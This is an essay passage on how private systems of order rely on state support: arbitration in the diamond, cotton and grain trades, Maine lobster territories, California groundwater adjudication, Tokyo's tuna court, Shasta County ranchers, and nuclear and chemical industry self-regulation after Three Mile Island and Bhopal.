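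New York courts still work this way. In *Matter of Paluch v Kohn*, the court quoted the test from Goldfinger's case when it upheld a refusal to confirm an award. In September 2026, an appeals court vacated an umpire's decision in a dispute over ground rent because he had been in direct contact with the landlord's lawyer, according to the New York Appellate Digest (2026).

### Help that comes before the award

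Most of the state's help to the club comes earlier, and much of it consists of refusing to hear members' disputes. Bernstein notes that a member's promise to arbitrate is legally binding. If he sues another member over a diamond deal, the club can fine or expel him, and the court will refuse to hear the case unless the club has declined it. A dealer who expects to lose before the arbitrators therefore can't take the dispute to a judge instead. If courts heard these cases, the club would have to rely on expulsion alone to stop members from suing.

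Bankruptcy law conflicts with the club's rules. A public bankruptcy can release a debtor from part of what he owes, but the club doesn't recognise the release. It suspends a member who goes bankrupt and will consider taking him back only if he arranges to pay his creditors in full. In 1965 a New York court upheld the club's right to suspend a member who had broken these rules, so the state let a private group punish people for using debt relief that the state itself provided.

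Public courts also help the trade get financing. Banks lend to dealers under ordinary contracts that a court will enforce, although they also consider a dealer's character. The large dealers with the best access to bank loans then sell stones on credit to smaller dealers. Some of the credit dealers give each other on a handshake therefore begins as a loan that a court would enforce.

The claim that the state helped to create the club rests on events in 1920, when New York passed an Arbitration Act and a Jewish Court of Arbitration held its first session in the city. Prominent Jews had worried that poor immigrants would embarrass the community by quarrelling in the public courts. The new tribunal was free and worked in Yiddish, and its well-connected judges helped the parties with money and jobs. The community shunned Jews who took each other to outside courts.

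Officials welcomed the tribunal's help. Public courts declined to reverse its decisions and sent it cases. After one man slapped another at a cantors' concert, a magistrate referred the case to the tribunal as soon as he learned that both were Jewish, without hearing the details. The diamond dealers came from this Jewish community, used its rabbinical courts and depended on its good opinion. On this view, the special needs of the diamond business do not explain their club.

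The history makes it hard to argue that the club developed independently of the state, but it doesn't show that the Act of 1920 produced the habit of private judging. Jewish law had forbidden Jews to take commercial disputes with each other to gentile courts long before that, and Bernstein finds old precedents for the club's three-person panels and even for its handshakes. New York had also approved of arbitration since at least 1829, by Judge Alexander's account. The important change in 1920 was that a promise to arbitrate future disputes, which every member of the club signs, became binding. So the dealers probably took the custom of private judging from their community but rely on the state to keep members from going to court instead.

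Some of the power behind the club was private. When Bernstein wrote, the De Beers cartel controlled 80 to 85 per cent of the world's supply of rough diamonds. As the trade spread to new countries, the World Federation wanted the newcomers to set up bourses and arbitrate their disputes, and the cartel's selling organisation backed it. Manufacturers learned that they had to follow the established rules to get a steady supply of stones. People who cite diamond dealers as proof that order doesn't need a dominant power ought to mention that the dealers had one, though it was a company.

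Even with such backing, the system was under strain by 1992. Younger dealers were writing down terms that their elders would have left to a handshake. The federation's president worried that dealers were becoming more concerned with their "rights", and that the trade would slowly lose its independence from the law unless the bourses could settle disputes quickly and predictably. By 2012 Richman was describing India as gradually overtaking New York and Antwerp. When a trade spreads out like this, news of a breach travels less reliably among people who don't know each other, and the business a New York dealer risks by cheating may be worth less than it was. In the calculation above, this lowers *F*, so it matters more whether the courts can collect.

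### Cotton and grain

The American cotton trade has judged its own disputes since the mid-1800s. Its tribunals are a useful comparison because cotton is bulky and its merchants share no religious community. *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein 2001) concentrates on two of these tribunals. The Memphis Cotton Exchange, whose 90 member firms typically handled about three-quarters of the country's cotton trade, mostly hears disputes between merchants, and a Board of Appeals hears disputes between merchants and textile mills. Each side's trade association appoints one of the Board's two arbitrators, who can call in a third if they disagree but did not need to in 28 cases between 1975 and 1996.

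These tribunals judge very differently from the Diamond Dealers Club. They write opinions and apply detailed rules even when they dislike the result. Someone who breaks a contract to sell cotton to a mill owes the difference between the contract price and the market price, plus half a cent a pound, but nothing for the business the mill lost as a result. The rules contain no general duty of good faith. In 1985 the arbitrators in Memphis wrote that a penalty they were imposing was unjust, but that they had committed themselves to follow the rules.

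The tribunals are also quick. Between 1978 and 1991 the Exchange took 39 days on average from complaint to decision, and never more than 84. A small merchant with a good claim against a big mill needs that speed, because in a public court the mill's lawyers might keep the case going until he was out of business.

Federal law lets the winner have a court enter an award from either tribunal as a judgment, and the Board's procedures direct the parties to a court in Memphis. As in the diamond trade, Bernstein found that winners rarely needed to go to court. A merchant who defies an award risks expulsion, which the associations publicise widely. Membership strongly affects how much a merchant can earn at home, and he can't take part in the international trade without it.

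Members of the Exchange have to buy their memberships. If a member won't pay an award, the Exchange can also auction his membership and give the proceeds to the party he owes. Memberships once sold for about $20,000 but were worth only about $2,500 by 1997, so this threat has lost most of its force.

The mills' association doesn't expel members who ignore an award, perhaps because a mill can make money without belonging. Mills usually pay anyway, which is hard to explain if expulsion is what keeps order. There are few mills, so merchants and bankers soon hear about one that hasn't paid. Sellers may then all refuse to supply it with cotton, or they may demand a higher price or cash before delivery. No committee has to order this, and it works much more like the gossip of the Shasta County ranchers than like a court.

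According to Bernstein, both merchants and mills comply unless they are bankrupt or in severe financial trouble. This fits the calculation, since a firm about to close has little future trade to lose. The merchants' associations partly address this by suspending insolvent members. In practice, they don't readmit a member until he has repaid his fellow members in full, including any debts a bankruptcy court has excused. Some merchants who were refused readmission then paid and were let in. But the threat works only on merchants who want to return. Creditors have to pursue the rest in the public courts, if those merchants have anything left to collect.

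The state also helps merchants in ways unrelated to collecting awards. Many cotton disputes are about quality, and in 1972 the industry arranged for a section of the US Department of Agriculture in Memphis to judge it. Merchants who had, in Bernstein's words, "almost entirely opted out" of public law were relying on public officials to assess their cotton.

The merchants also used the state's powers in disputes with outsiders, against whom private sanctions were weakest. In 1995 the Exchange set up a separate panel for disputes involving non-members and gave it power under federal or Tennessee arbitration law to issue subpoenas, the legal orders that make people hand over evidence. The Exchange's board disliked the idea but gave in because a lawyer advised that outsiders would otherwise not think the panel fair.

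The Exchange has also shown respect for public law in its own decisions. In 1971 its arbitrators refused to take part in a case about a deal that the parties admitted broke government regulations. They added that the parties would have been wise to settle as quickly and quietly as possible.

Grain merchants have a similar arrangement. Richman notes that members of the National Grain and Feed Association must submit disputes with each other to its arbitrators, and that the association may suspend or expel anyone who refuses or who ignores an award. The arbitrators consult the association's trade rules and trade practice before any statute. As with cotton awards, federal arbitration law lets a court enforce a grain award and halt a lawsuit over a dispute the parties had agreed to arbitrate.

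Richman's label for these associations, order without law, seems right for the cotton mills, at least while they are solvent. He is also right about why the merchants usually pay. But he classifies the associations only by who punishes a merchant for ignoring an award, which leaves out the officials who grade the cotton and the judges who hold the parties to arbitration.

### The Maghribi traders and the medieval fairs

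American merchants have good courts to fall back on, so their example can't show what happens without them, but older trades might. The most famous example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh century who traded around the Mediterranean and left many of their letters in the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue. A merchant in Egypt would send goods to an agent in a place like Sicily, who could sell them and lie about the price. The distance made it hard to catch the agent and harder to sue him.

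In articles published in 1989 and 1993, the economic historian Avner Greif argued that the traders solved this problem by acting as a coalition. They hired one another as agents and passed on news of misconduct in their letters. If an agent cheated one member, none of the others would employ him until he had made amends.

Greif's model explains why it is cheaper for merchants to boycott a thief together than for each to punish his own agents. In an invented example, an agent can steal 50 today, and with a *δ* of 0.9, each extra 1 a year from next year on is worth 9 to him now. If no merchant will hire a thief, an employer can keep the agent honest by paying him about 5.6 a year more than he could earn elsewhere, because 9 × 5.6 is just over 50. If a thief could expect to recover half of that extra pay by working for other merchants, the employer would have to pay about 11.1 more.

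Greif's model also explains why a merchant in Tunis would turn away a capable agent for once robbing somebody else in Cairo. A known cheat can expect fewer job offers, so he has less to lose by cheating again, and it would take a higher wage to keep him honest. The merchant joins the boycott without being forced to, because an agent with a clean record costs less.

In 2012, Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued that the letters don't show a closed coalition punishing cheats collectively, and that the traders used courts and legal agreements alongside their reputations. Greif replied that year that the law played only a marginal part in controlling agents overseas. He accused his critics of repeatedly citing legal cases unrelated to long-distance trade.

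If Greif is right about the cases, his critics lose much of their evidence, but a shortage of lawsuits doesn't prove that courts were unimportant, for the same reasons as with diamonds. Many lawsuits wouldn't rule out a boycott either, since cotton merchants have both boycotts and enforceable awards. The most important letters are those in which a merchant with no stake in a quarrel refuses to deal with the person at fault, and the two sides disagree about whether Greif's examples show this. The Jewish courts of the time also operated with the permission of Muslim rulers, so a trader who never went to a ruler's own judge might still have used a tribunal that owed part of its authority to the state. The Maghribi traders are therefore much weaker evidence for order without a state than their fame suggests, although Greif's model would still be a good account of how such an order could work.

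The medieval fairs had officials, although Richman took their merchant judges as another case of private coercion. In Champagne, the counts appointed wardens to run the fair court, with sergeants to carry out its orders, and the king of France's men later took over. At the English fair of St Ives, the abbot of Ramsey owned the court and his officers ran it. A lord's officers could act against a debtor directly, though merchants may well have shunned him too.

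### If the courts closed

Suppose New York's civil courts stopped hearing cases about diamond contracts and awards, but the police still protected dealers carrying stones in the street. Most dealers would probably still pay what they owed, because they want to keep trading. A dealer who had already fled would be no harder to catch than he is now. But someone who won a large award against a retiring or failing dealer could no longer seize that dealer's house or bank account in the city. Losers would suffer too, because someone in Lisker's position would have nobody to complain to about the chairman. Dealers who distrusted the panel might choose their trading partners more carefully, or leave.

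The indirect effects are harder to judge. If banks couldn't enforce their loans, they would lend less to the large dealers, who would have less credit to pass on. Smaller dealers would then do less business, so a good name would be worth less to them. But a cheat would also have fewer other trades to turn to, so he would fear the club's punishments more.

If the courts stayed open but stopped recognising arbitration, the club would have to compete with them. Any member who expected his colleagues to rule against him could ask a judge to decide instead, and would do so whenever the amount at stake was worth more to him than his membership. This might well hurt the club more than closing the courts altogether.

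The cotton trade would lose little in ordinary cases, where mills and merchants pay because they need each other. The main losers would be creditors of failing firms and outsiders, who have the most use for a panel with legal powers. Merchants might respond by demanding the full bond before a hearing, which the Exchange's rules already allow, or by selling to weak firms only for cash. Both would protect the seller but keep some small firms out of the market. Grain merchants would face similar choices.

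How much the Maghribi traders would lose without courts depends on who is right about their letters. On Greif's account, the loss would hardly affect an agent in Sicily. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, merchants would lose one of their main ways of holding an agent to his agreement and would have to rely more on relatives and old friends. The fairs would change the most. Without the wardens and their sergeants, a merchant court could still announce that a man hadn't paid, but the other merchants would have to keep him out of the fair themselves.

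## Licences, property rules and official permission

A court confirms a diamond dealer's arbitration award after a dispute, but officials can shape an informal order long before one arises, by deciding who may enter a trade, what its members own and which complaints the government will hear. Maine's lobster fishers and southern California's groundwater users, both famous for managing a shared resource themselves, did so under such decisions. Maine's law never recognised the fishers' best-known custom, whereas a California court turned the water users' agreement into a decree.

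### Lobster territories

James Acheson, an anthropologist at the University of Maine, made the state's lobster fishers famous in *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* (1988). The law requires them to hold a state licence. Waring and Acheson explain in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* (2017) that in practice they also need the acceptance of a "harbor gang", the group of fishers who work from a particular harbour. A gang has between eight and about 50 boats and claims an area of sea, usually less than 100 square miles. Mature lobsters range over only about 32 kilometres in a year, so a gang that keeps others out can hope to catch later the lobsters it leaves in the water now. Local teenagers who start with a few traps have the best chance of being accepted, while newcomers who have another income and bring many traps can expect rougher treatment.

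Fishers who find a stranger's traps in their territory may start with a warning. If he ignores it, somebody cuts the lines between his traps and their buoys, which makes the traps almost impossible to recover. Victims often retaliate, and sometimes territory changes hands as a result. Around 1960, fishers from upper Muscongus Bay began setting traps at the mouth of the bay and came into conflict with fishers from two other harbours. After years of trap cutting, the upper-bay fishers had turned part of their rivals' territory into a shared fishing ground.

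Soundings reported in *Maine shooting has roots in a generations-old conflict between lobstering statutes* that the islanders' claim to exclusive fishing rights appears nowhere in Maine law. Damaging another person's traps, which is how the gangs punish intruders, is illegal. So the law protects a licensed stranger who sets traps in a gang's territory.

It rarely does him much good because, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Backstory*, the marine police seldom have enough evidence to intervene. Acheson told the paper that the traps are usually far from shore and that fog, darkness or 300 yards of distance can hide what a fisher does. If wardens could reliably catch people who cut traps, any licence holder could fish where he liked, and the territories would probably disappear. The territories therefore depend on the state's failure to enforce one of its own laws. This dependence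 is much weaker than the Diamond Dealers Club's reliance on the courts, because there would be no state enforcement without a state either.

The police may still limit how far the gangs go. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lobster dispute turns violent on Maine island* (2009) describes generations of cut lines and warning shots. That July, police said, a lobsterman on Matinicus Island shot in the neck a man he had known for decades. Because the state seldom prosecutes trap cutting but takes shootings seriously, gangs can still punish an intruder by cutting his traps, which costs him money but doesn't kill him. Nobody knows whether they would stick to that punishment without any police, since they have never had to operate without them.

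### What the gangs left to the state

State laws set the main limits on which lobsters fishers may keep, although admirers of the gangs sometimes credit them with conserving lobsters as well. Saunders, in *A Sea Change Off the Coast of Maine*, dates statutory regulation of the industry to the 1870s, a few decades before the gangs emerged.

In 1933 Maine set a minimum and a maximum size for lobsters that fishers sold. Large lobsters are valuable breeders, so the whole industry gains if everyone throws them back, but each fisher earns more by selling the ones he catches. Reformers first proposed the law in 1905, but disagreements between counties delayed it for 28 years. By the time it passed, catches had collapsed, prices were low, and nearly a third of lobster fishers had left the industry in four years. Waring and Acheson conclude that neither individuals nor gangs would adopt the limits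 voluntarily.

Fishers did take up another conservation practice on their own. Under a law of 1917, wardens bought egg-bearing females from the pounds where dealers kept live lobsters, marked their tails and released them, and nobody could legally take a marked lobster. After the Second World War, fishers began marking the egg-bearing females in their own traps, and they give up little by doing so. The custom still relies on the law, because marking a lobster protects it only if the next person to trap it releases it, as the law requires. Other fishers also make trouble for anyone who doesn't.

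Limits on the number of traps are a better test of what the gangs could do alone, because for decades the legislature did nothing. Each fisher gains by setting more traps, but if they all do it they catch fewer lobsters per trap and tangle each other's lines. Many had wanted a limit since the 1950s, but those in the north-east wanted 400 traps and those in the south 1,600, and bills failed in 17 successive legislatures. In the 1970s four island gangs gave up waiting and set their own limits. All four already defended the whole boundary of their territory, and their members knew and trusted each other. Larger and looser gangs on the mainland never managed to set limits.

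Some islands then went to the state anyway. Swan's Island obtained an official conservation zone with a limit of 475 traps in 1984, and Monhegan got its own zone in 1998, after a dispute with mainland fishers in which somebody sank a boat. *Capturing the Commons* reports that the islanders accepted much stricter rules than the rest of Maine, on condition that state wardens enforced them and kept out people from other harbours. This gave the islanders legal protection for territory they had been defending by cutting trap lines.

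A 1995 law extended something like this to the whole coast, dividing it into seven zones, each with a council elected by licence holders. If two-thirds of a zone's voters approve a council's proposal on a subject like trap limits, it becomes a state regulation. Within three years every zone had limited its fishers to between 600 and 800 traps each. *Lobster Co-Management Law* (2000) notes that the marine department and the legislature kept most of the authority over the fishery.

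| Rule | Where it comes from | What a fisher risks by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a licence | State law | Action by wardens |
| Keep only lobsters of legal size | State law | Action by wardens, and trouble from other fishers |
| Stay out of another gang's territory | Custom | Warnings and cut traps |
| Leave other people's traps alone | State law | Retaliation, and occasionally prosecution |
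| Respect an island's own trap limit | Agreement among islanders | Trouble from other islanders |
| Respect a zone's trap limit | Vote of licence holders under state law | Action by wardens |

Fishers could once get a licence by paying a small fee, according to Fishermen's Voice's *From the Crowe's Nest*, so only the gangs could keep people out. The state now restricts entry too, mostly to teenagers who commit to several years in the trade. Brewer (2012), in *Revisiting Maine's lobster commons*, finds that state government largely supports the customary system. She also finds that boat captains have gained influence through it, while their crews and other people in the fishing villages have been left with little say and few other jobs.

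Brewer's work also gives some reason to be careful about calling the fishery a success of either custom or law. Lobsters have become extremely abundant, but the likely causes include water temperature, a decline in predators and the bait that fishers put in their traps. The zones' trap limits probably slowed the growth in the number of traps without reducing the total.

The informal rules may also be weaker than they looked when Acheson first described them. Perry argues in a law review comment that lobster fishers under unusual financial stress stopped honouring each other's informal rights, and that the state had to step in to enforce them. He admits that the evidence is thin. His argument does fit the reasoning about close-knit groups, since a fall in lobster prices makes future fishing worth less. Prices were low in the summer of the Matinicus shooting.

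### How a lawsuit divided the Raymond Basin

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom wrote her dissertation on groundwater near Los Angeles (Ostrom 1965). *Dividing the Waters*, by her former student Blomquist (1992), compares eight such cases. The president of the institute that published the book introduced it as proof that people can manage scarce water without a "water czar". That is true of the Raymond Basin, the area around Pasadena where users first worked out the method, but they did so during a lawsuit.

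State property rules had helped cause the problem. Owners of land above the basin had a right to reasonable use of the water. Other people could acquire a right to any surplus by taking it. If there was no surplus, someone who openly took another's water for five years could gain a lasting "prescriptive" right to it. Nobody could easily tell whether there was a surplus, so lawyers often advised their clients to pump as much as they needed and defend themselves later. A user who held back to protect the basin risked ending up with a smaller right than one who didn't.

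Pasadena's wells fell by more than 100 feet between 1922 and 1937. City officials called the other main users together and tried to negotiate a cut, but the talks failed. Pasadena could have stopped the decline by itself only by halving its own pumping and buying much more expensive water from the Colorado River, while its neighbours went on using cheap groundwater. In September 1937 it sued the city of Alhambra and other large users instead. The judge, Frank Collier, made Pasadena add everyone who pumped more than 100 acre-feet a year, which brought the number of defendants to thirty. (An acre-foot would cover an acre of land to a depth of one foot.)

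In 1939 the court asked the state's Division of Water Resources to establish the facts, at the parties' expense. Two years later, the division's draft report put the safe yield, the amount users could pump without running the basin down, at 21,900 acre-feet a year. Actual pumping and claimed rights came to 29,400. Users also learned that they had been overdrawing the basin every year since 1913.

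Once they had those figures, most of the parties resumed negotiating. A committee of seven lawyers and engineers drafted an agreement in 1943, and all but one of the parties eventually signed. Each user admitted that, for more than five years, it had openly taken water that the others had a claim to. They had therefore all gained prescriptive rights against each other, and nobody's right ranked above anyone else's. Everyone would cut back by the same proportion, about a third, to bring the total down to the safe yield.

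The same users had failed to agree before the lawsuit, when everyone could keep pumping if talks broke down. After the lawsuit began, failure to agree meant a trial, under rules so unsettled that several users might keep all their water or lose it all. Suppose a water company pumps 900 acre-feet a year and thinks it has a two-in-three chance of keeping the full amount and a one-in-three chance of losing it all. A trial would leave it with 600 on average, and it would also have to pay legal bills. The settlement gives it 600 for certain. Before the lawsuit, the company would have refused 600 because it was already pumping 900.

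More had changed than the threat of a trial. The users had a common set of facts, one lawyer was acting for sixteen of them, and Colorado River water had begun to reach Pasadena in 1941. So the comparison can't isolate the effect of the threat, although the common facts also came from the court, through its own inquiry.

Judge Collier adopted the agreement in December 1944. The Division of Water Resources became the watermaster, responsible for measuring pumping and reporting whether users kept to their shares. Users could lease or sell those shares to each other. The one holdout, the California-Michigan Land and Water Company, had been pumping more than 800 acre-feet a year when the suit began. The decree recognised a past use of 521 acre-feet and cut it to 359. The company appealed, arguing that nobody had taken its water because it had never run short. An appeal court agreed, but the state's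 supreme court restored Collier's judgment in 1949. Its majority thought that if a court waited until the wells failed, it would be too late to save the basin.

The users most clearly needed the state here. Gossip is unlikely to make a water company give up more than half its supply, and the company had signed no agreement that the other users could enforce. If it had kept pumping freely, the others would also have had less reason to limit their own pumping.

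Blomquist reports that in more than 45 years nobody had to use sanctions against overpumping. As with the empty courtroom, we can't tell from the lack of sanctions how much the threat of them mattered. Complying was also easier than it sounds, because users bought imported water to meet their growing needs. Unfortunately, the ruling also gave pumpers in other basins a reason to pump more while they still could, because they saw that their shares might one day depend on past use.

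Californians still take this route. JD Supra's *Second District Court of Appeal Affirms Judgment in California's First Comprehensive Groundwater* recounts how landowners and water companies in the Las Posas Valley negotiated a settlement with public agencies, which a court then made binding. Several landowners and two water companies objected, but they lost in March 2026, according to O'Melveny's *Las Posas Valley Groundwater Adjudication*. The watermaster is a public agency supervised by the court.

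### The right to organise

Ostrom drew on the California basins, along with fisheries, forests and irrigation systems around the world, in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She listed eight features she found in long-lasting arrangements for sharing a resource. One is that outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. She called this "minimal" recognition because officials only have to treat the users' rules as legitimate, without writing them or punishing anybody.

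Her reason is that a single member who wants to break a rule can undo an arrangement that everyone else likes. Suppose the fishers in a bay draw lots for the best spots, and one of them draws a bad spot. If officials think only the government can make fishing rules, he can ask them to declare the lottery void. The others then can't punish him without getting into trouble themselves. New York's courts protect the Diamond Dealers Club from this kind of challenge when they refuse to hear a member who promised to arbitrate.

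The two main cases here fit the principle only roughly. In the Raymond Basin, recognition would not have been enough, because users had to bind a company that rejected their rules. In Maine, gangs kept their territories for most of a century without even that, since the law gave every licence holder the right to ignore the territories. Officials left trap cutters alone, which could be called tacit recognition, but if any failure to interfere counts as recognition, almost no surviving arrangement could be evidence against the principle.

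Still, the islanders who asked for official zones seem to have felt the lack of recognition once mainland boats began to crowd them. But recognition does not guarantee success. Users of the Mojave River basins had access to the same state courts as Pasadena, yet Blomquist classes their case as an institutional failure.

### When officials want private order

Governments sometimes do much more than tolerate a group's rules. Feldman (2006), in *The Tuna Court*, describes a tribunal that the state created for tuna merchants at Tokyo's Tsukiji market. Its rules came from a government ordinance, but its five judges were auctioneers, one from each firm that sold tuna there. A buyer who cut open a fish and found parasites could bring it to them the same morning and ask for a lower price. (Tsukiji closed in 2018, and the tuna auctions now take place at Toyosu, the market described in Air Mail's *Better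 Fish to Fry*.)

Tuna merchants saw each other every day, so on the usual theory they should have settled complaints by informal norms. Feldman argues that they used formal law because it worked better. The Tuna Court was fast and cheap, and in his view it strengthened their relationships. But the Tokyo Metropolitan Government ran the market under a national wholesale law that complicates his argument. As The Laboratorium's *Scholarship Survey* (2006) points out, sellers could not lower a price after the auction except in special circumstances, such as a ruling by the court, so an informal refund would have been illegal. Buyers disputed about 2 per cent of some 3,000 fish a day, or roughly 60, but this can't show that they preferred the court to informal settlement, because the law had ruled out informal settlement. The merchants were partly responsible for this, because they had asked the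 state to make the court the only way to get a price cut.

American whalers developed customs that judges later adopted. Off Cape Cod, whalers killed finback whales with explosive lances. The whales sank and surfaced days later, often far away. By custom, a whale belonged to whoever had killed it, and a person who found it on a beach and sent word received a small fee. In *Ghen v Rich* (1881), a finder had sold the whale instead. A federal judge in Massachusetts upheld the custom, reasoning that nobody would hunt finbacks if any passer-by could keep the catch. The whalers might well have enforced the custom among themselves without him, but he could also enforce it against a finder who didn't need a good reputation among whalers.

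In the article that traced the Diamond Dealers Club to New York's Jewish Court of Arbitration, the legal scholar Tehila Sagy argues that states often promote private orders on purpose. A state may only acknowledge a group's tribunal, or it may push reluctant people into using it. One motive is to save the courts work. In the 1930s a former judge, Andrew Bruce, had his students study how Chinese associations in Chicago settled disputes, partly to find out how far they relieved the civil courts. Some American courts sent cases between Chinese litigants to their community's own association. Sagy thinks a group's leaders benefit most, while poorer members lose access to the courts and have to accept whatever the leaders decide.

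The theory covers only legal groups under a working state. Sagy excludes organised crime and militias, and accepts that private order can also arise where a state is too weak to prevent it, as in Palestinian refugee camps in Lebanon. The theory can't prove that private order always needs a state, because Sagy picked only cases that had a working one.

Shasta County is a harder case for the theory, because Ellickson made it the model of order without law. Sagy points to a 1945 statute that let the county's elected supervisors "close the range" in particular areas, which made cattle owners liable for more of the damage their strays caused. The state left an important property rule to local politics, where ranchers had most of the influence. In 1973 the supervisors closed one area after neighbours complained about three ranchers who let their cattle roam. Ranchers mockingly named it "Caton's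 Folly" after John Caton, a supervisor who had voted for the closure. Over the next decade, Caton persuaded his colleagues to reject every similar petition from the foothills of his district.

Officials also turned complainants away. When owners of small plots telephoned about stray cattle, the county's animal control officer told them about the cattle owners' rights on open range. On Sagy's reading, the officer should have told them that they could sometimes seize the animals or claim compensation. In most years his office impounded no cattle and issued no citations. Another official told a rancher that he would ignore it if the rancher castrated a neighbour's troublesome bull.

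Ellickson and Richman hold instead that Shasta's norms ran against state law. Owners generally accepted responsibility for damage by their cattle even on open range, where the law usually did not hold them liable. Because this norm was stricter on ranchers than the law was, it can't simply reflect the law, and it would be odd for a state captured by ranchers to have produced it.

But both explanations could be right, because they answer different questions. Ellickson and Richman explain what the norm required and why most people followed it, while Sagy explains why someone whose neighbour ignored it had so little chance of help from the county. Sagy is less convincing about motive. Legislators may have let counties decide where cattle could roam because conditions differ from place to place, and an officer who avoids rounding up cattle may just dislike the work. The officer's inaction mattered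 most to the owners of small plots, who were the ones telephoning him, since ranchers could usually deal with their grievances themselves.

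## Threatened regulation and competition law

Shasta County's officials helped the ranchers mostly by doing nothing. A government can also influence an industry by threatening to regulate it, because companies that expect one company's mistakes to bring rules on them all have a reason to police each other. But a group usually disciplines a member by refusing to deal with it, and when business rivals agree to do that, competition law may treat them as a cartel.

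### Why a common threat isn't enough

Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when companies fail to regulate themselves. Voters and legislators may not know or care which company was careless.

Suppose an industry has 20 companies. Any of them can save 10 a year by skimping on safety, but each one that does so adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would lead the government to impose strict new rules. The rules would cost every company 500. A company that skimps saves 10 and adds only 5 to its own expected losses, so it skimps. If all 20 do the same, the chance of new rules rises by 20 points, and each company expects to lose 100 to save 10.

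The threat gives the companies a reason to want restraint from each other, but it doesn't restrain any of them. That would take an extra penalty of at least 5 on a company that skimps, and somebody has to impose it. (A large company with a famous name might lose 2,000 under the new rules. It would expect to lose 20 by skimping, so it would take care even if nobody else did.)

The threat also has to depend on how the companies behave. If the government is certain to impose the rules, or certain not to, the companies can't change the outcome by policing each other.

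Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations had adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public and the government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. We would expect this if associations adopt codes to head off something worse, but it doesn't show whether anybody obeys them.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a small cooling malfunction led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident at one plant hurt the whole industry. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science opinion piece by the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to make its plants safer.

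The state had a part in this from the start. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter had recommended a body like INPO. CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, the abstract of a Stanford talk by INPO's former president James Ellis, though, credits industry leaders with forming the institute and giving up significant authority to it.

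INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other companies' plants, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to fool. The team writes a blunt report, and INPO gives the plant a numerical grade. INPO shows the grades to the industry's chief executives when they meet, so the head of a badly run company has to face people whose businesses he is putting at risk. It keeps the grades from the public, which Ellis counts among the reasons the system works, along with pressure from the industry and the effect of grades on insurance rates. The utilities own the most important insurer here, so they also share the cost of each other's accidents.

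Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), presents this as a surprising success for self-regulation by a community. Federal law had also helped to make the companies financial hostages of each other. The Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of all the country's large reactors to contribute if an accident causes more damage than a plant's own liability insurance covers.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants and can shut them, backed up INPO. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. In a better-known case, the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes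 it wanted.

The pressures on a badly run plant therefore came from several places:

| Pressure | Who applied it | What the state contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism from visiting inspectors | Peers | Nothing directly |
| A bad grade in front of other chief executives | Peers | The threat of tighter rules for everyone, which gave them a reason to care |
| Higher insurance premiums | An insurer owned by the utilities | A requirement to carry insurance |
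| Disclosure of a bad assessment to the NRC | INPO | The power that made disclosure frightening |
| A shutdown order | The NRC | All of it |

Peers did most of the routine work, and they probably did it better than officials could have, because an engineer from another plant can see things an outsider would miss. The state's part was largest when a company wouldn't listen. INPO could embarrass the company's managers and raise the company's costs, but a company willing to put up with both could keep running its reactor until the NRC stopped it.

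We can't easily tell how much safer INPO made the plants, because every company that ran an American nuclear plant joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The two bodies together did not prevent every serious lapse. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the top of the reactor vessel to a thin steel lining. If the lining had broken, the result could have been worse than Three Mile Island, according to Lochbaum (2017). Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor.

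The people who later wanted to copy INPO thought of it as working alongside government regulation. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reports that the panel was considering whether the body should give its evaluations to insurers and regulators, and that co-chairman Bill Reilly said it would need very strong backing from a public regulator. The other co-chairman, former senator Bob Graham, described the nuclear and chemical industries' own organisations as a complement to effective regulation, in remarks quoted by NEI Nuclear Notes (2011).

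The Oil & Gas Journal quoted the commission's argument that an industry's reputation depends on its "lowest-performing members". The journal found the idea of self-policing intriguing but expected oil companies to worry about exposing trade secrets to each other. Nuclear utilities had less reason to worry about this, because public regulation limited competition between them.

INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still work closely together. They jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in which the United States accounts to other governments for the safety of its plants.

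### Responsible Care and its missing penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

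Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no specific targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste without saying how much, so a company might satisfy it by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the results to the association with its chief executive's signature, but nobody had to check them. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but by the end of the 1990s it had never done so.

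The management scholars King and Lenox used the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) to test whether self-regulation can work without penalties. Optimists thought that members would learn from each other, adopt new values and be ashamed to fall behind. Pessimists expected dirty companies to join to improve their reputation and then do little. Membership might even hide carelessness by making careless companies look like careful ones.

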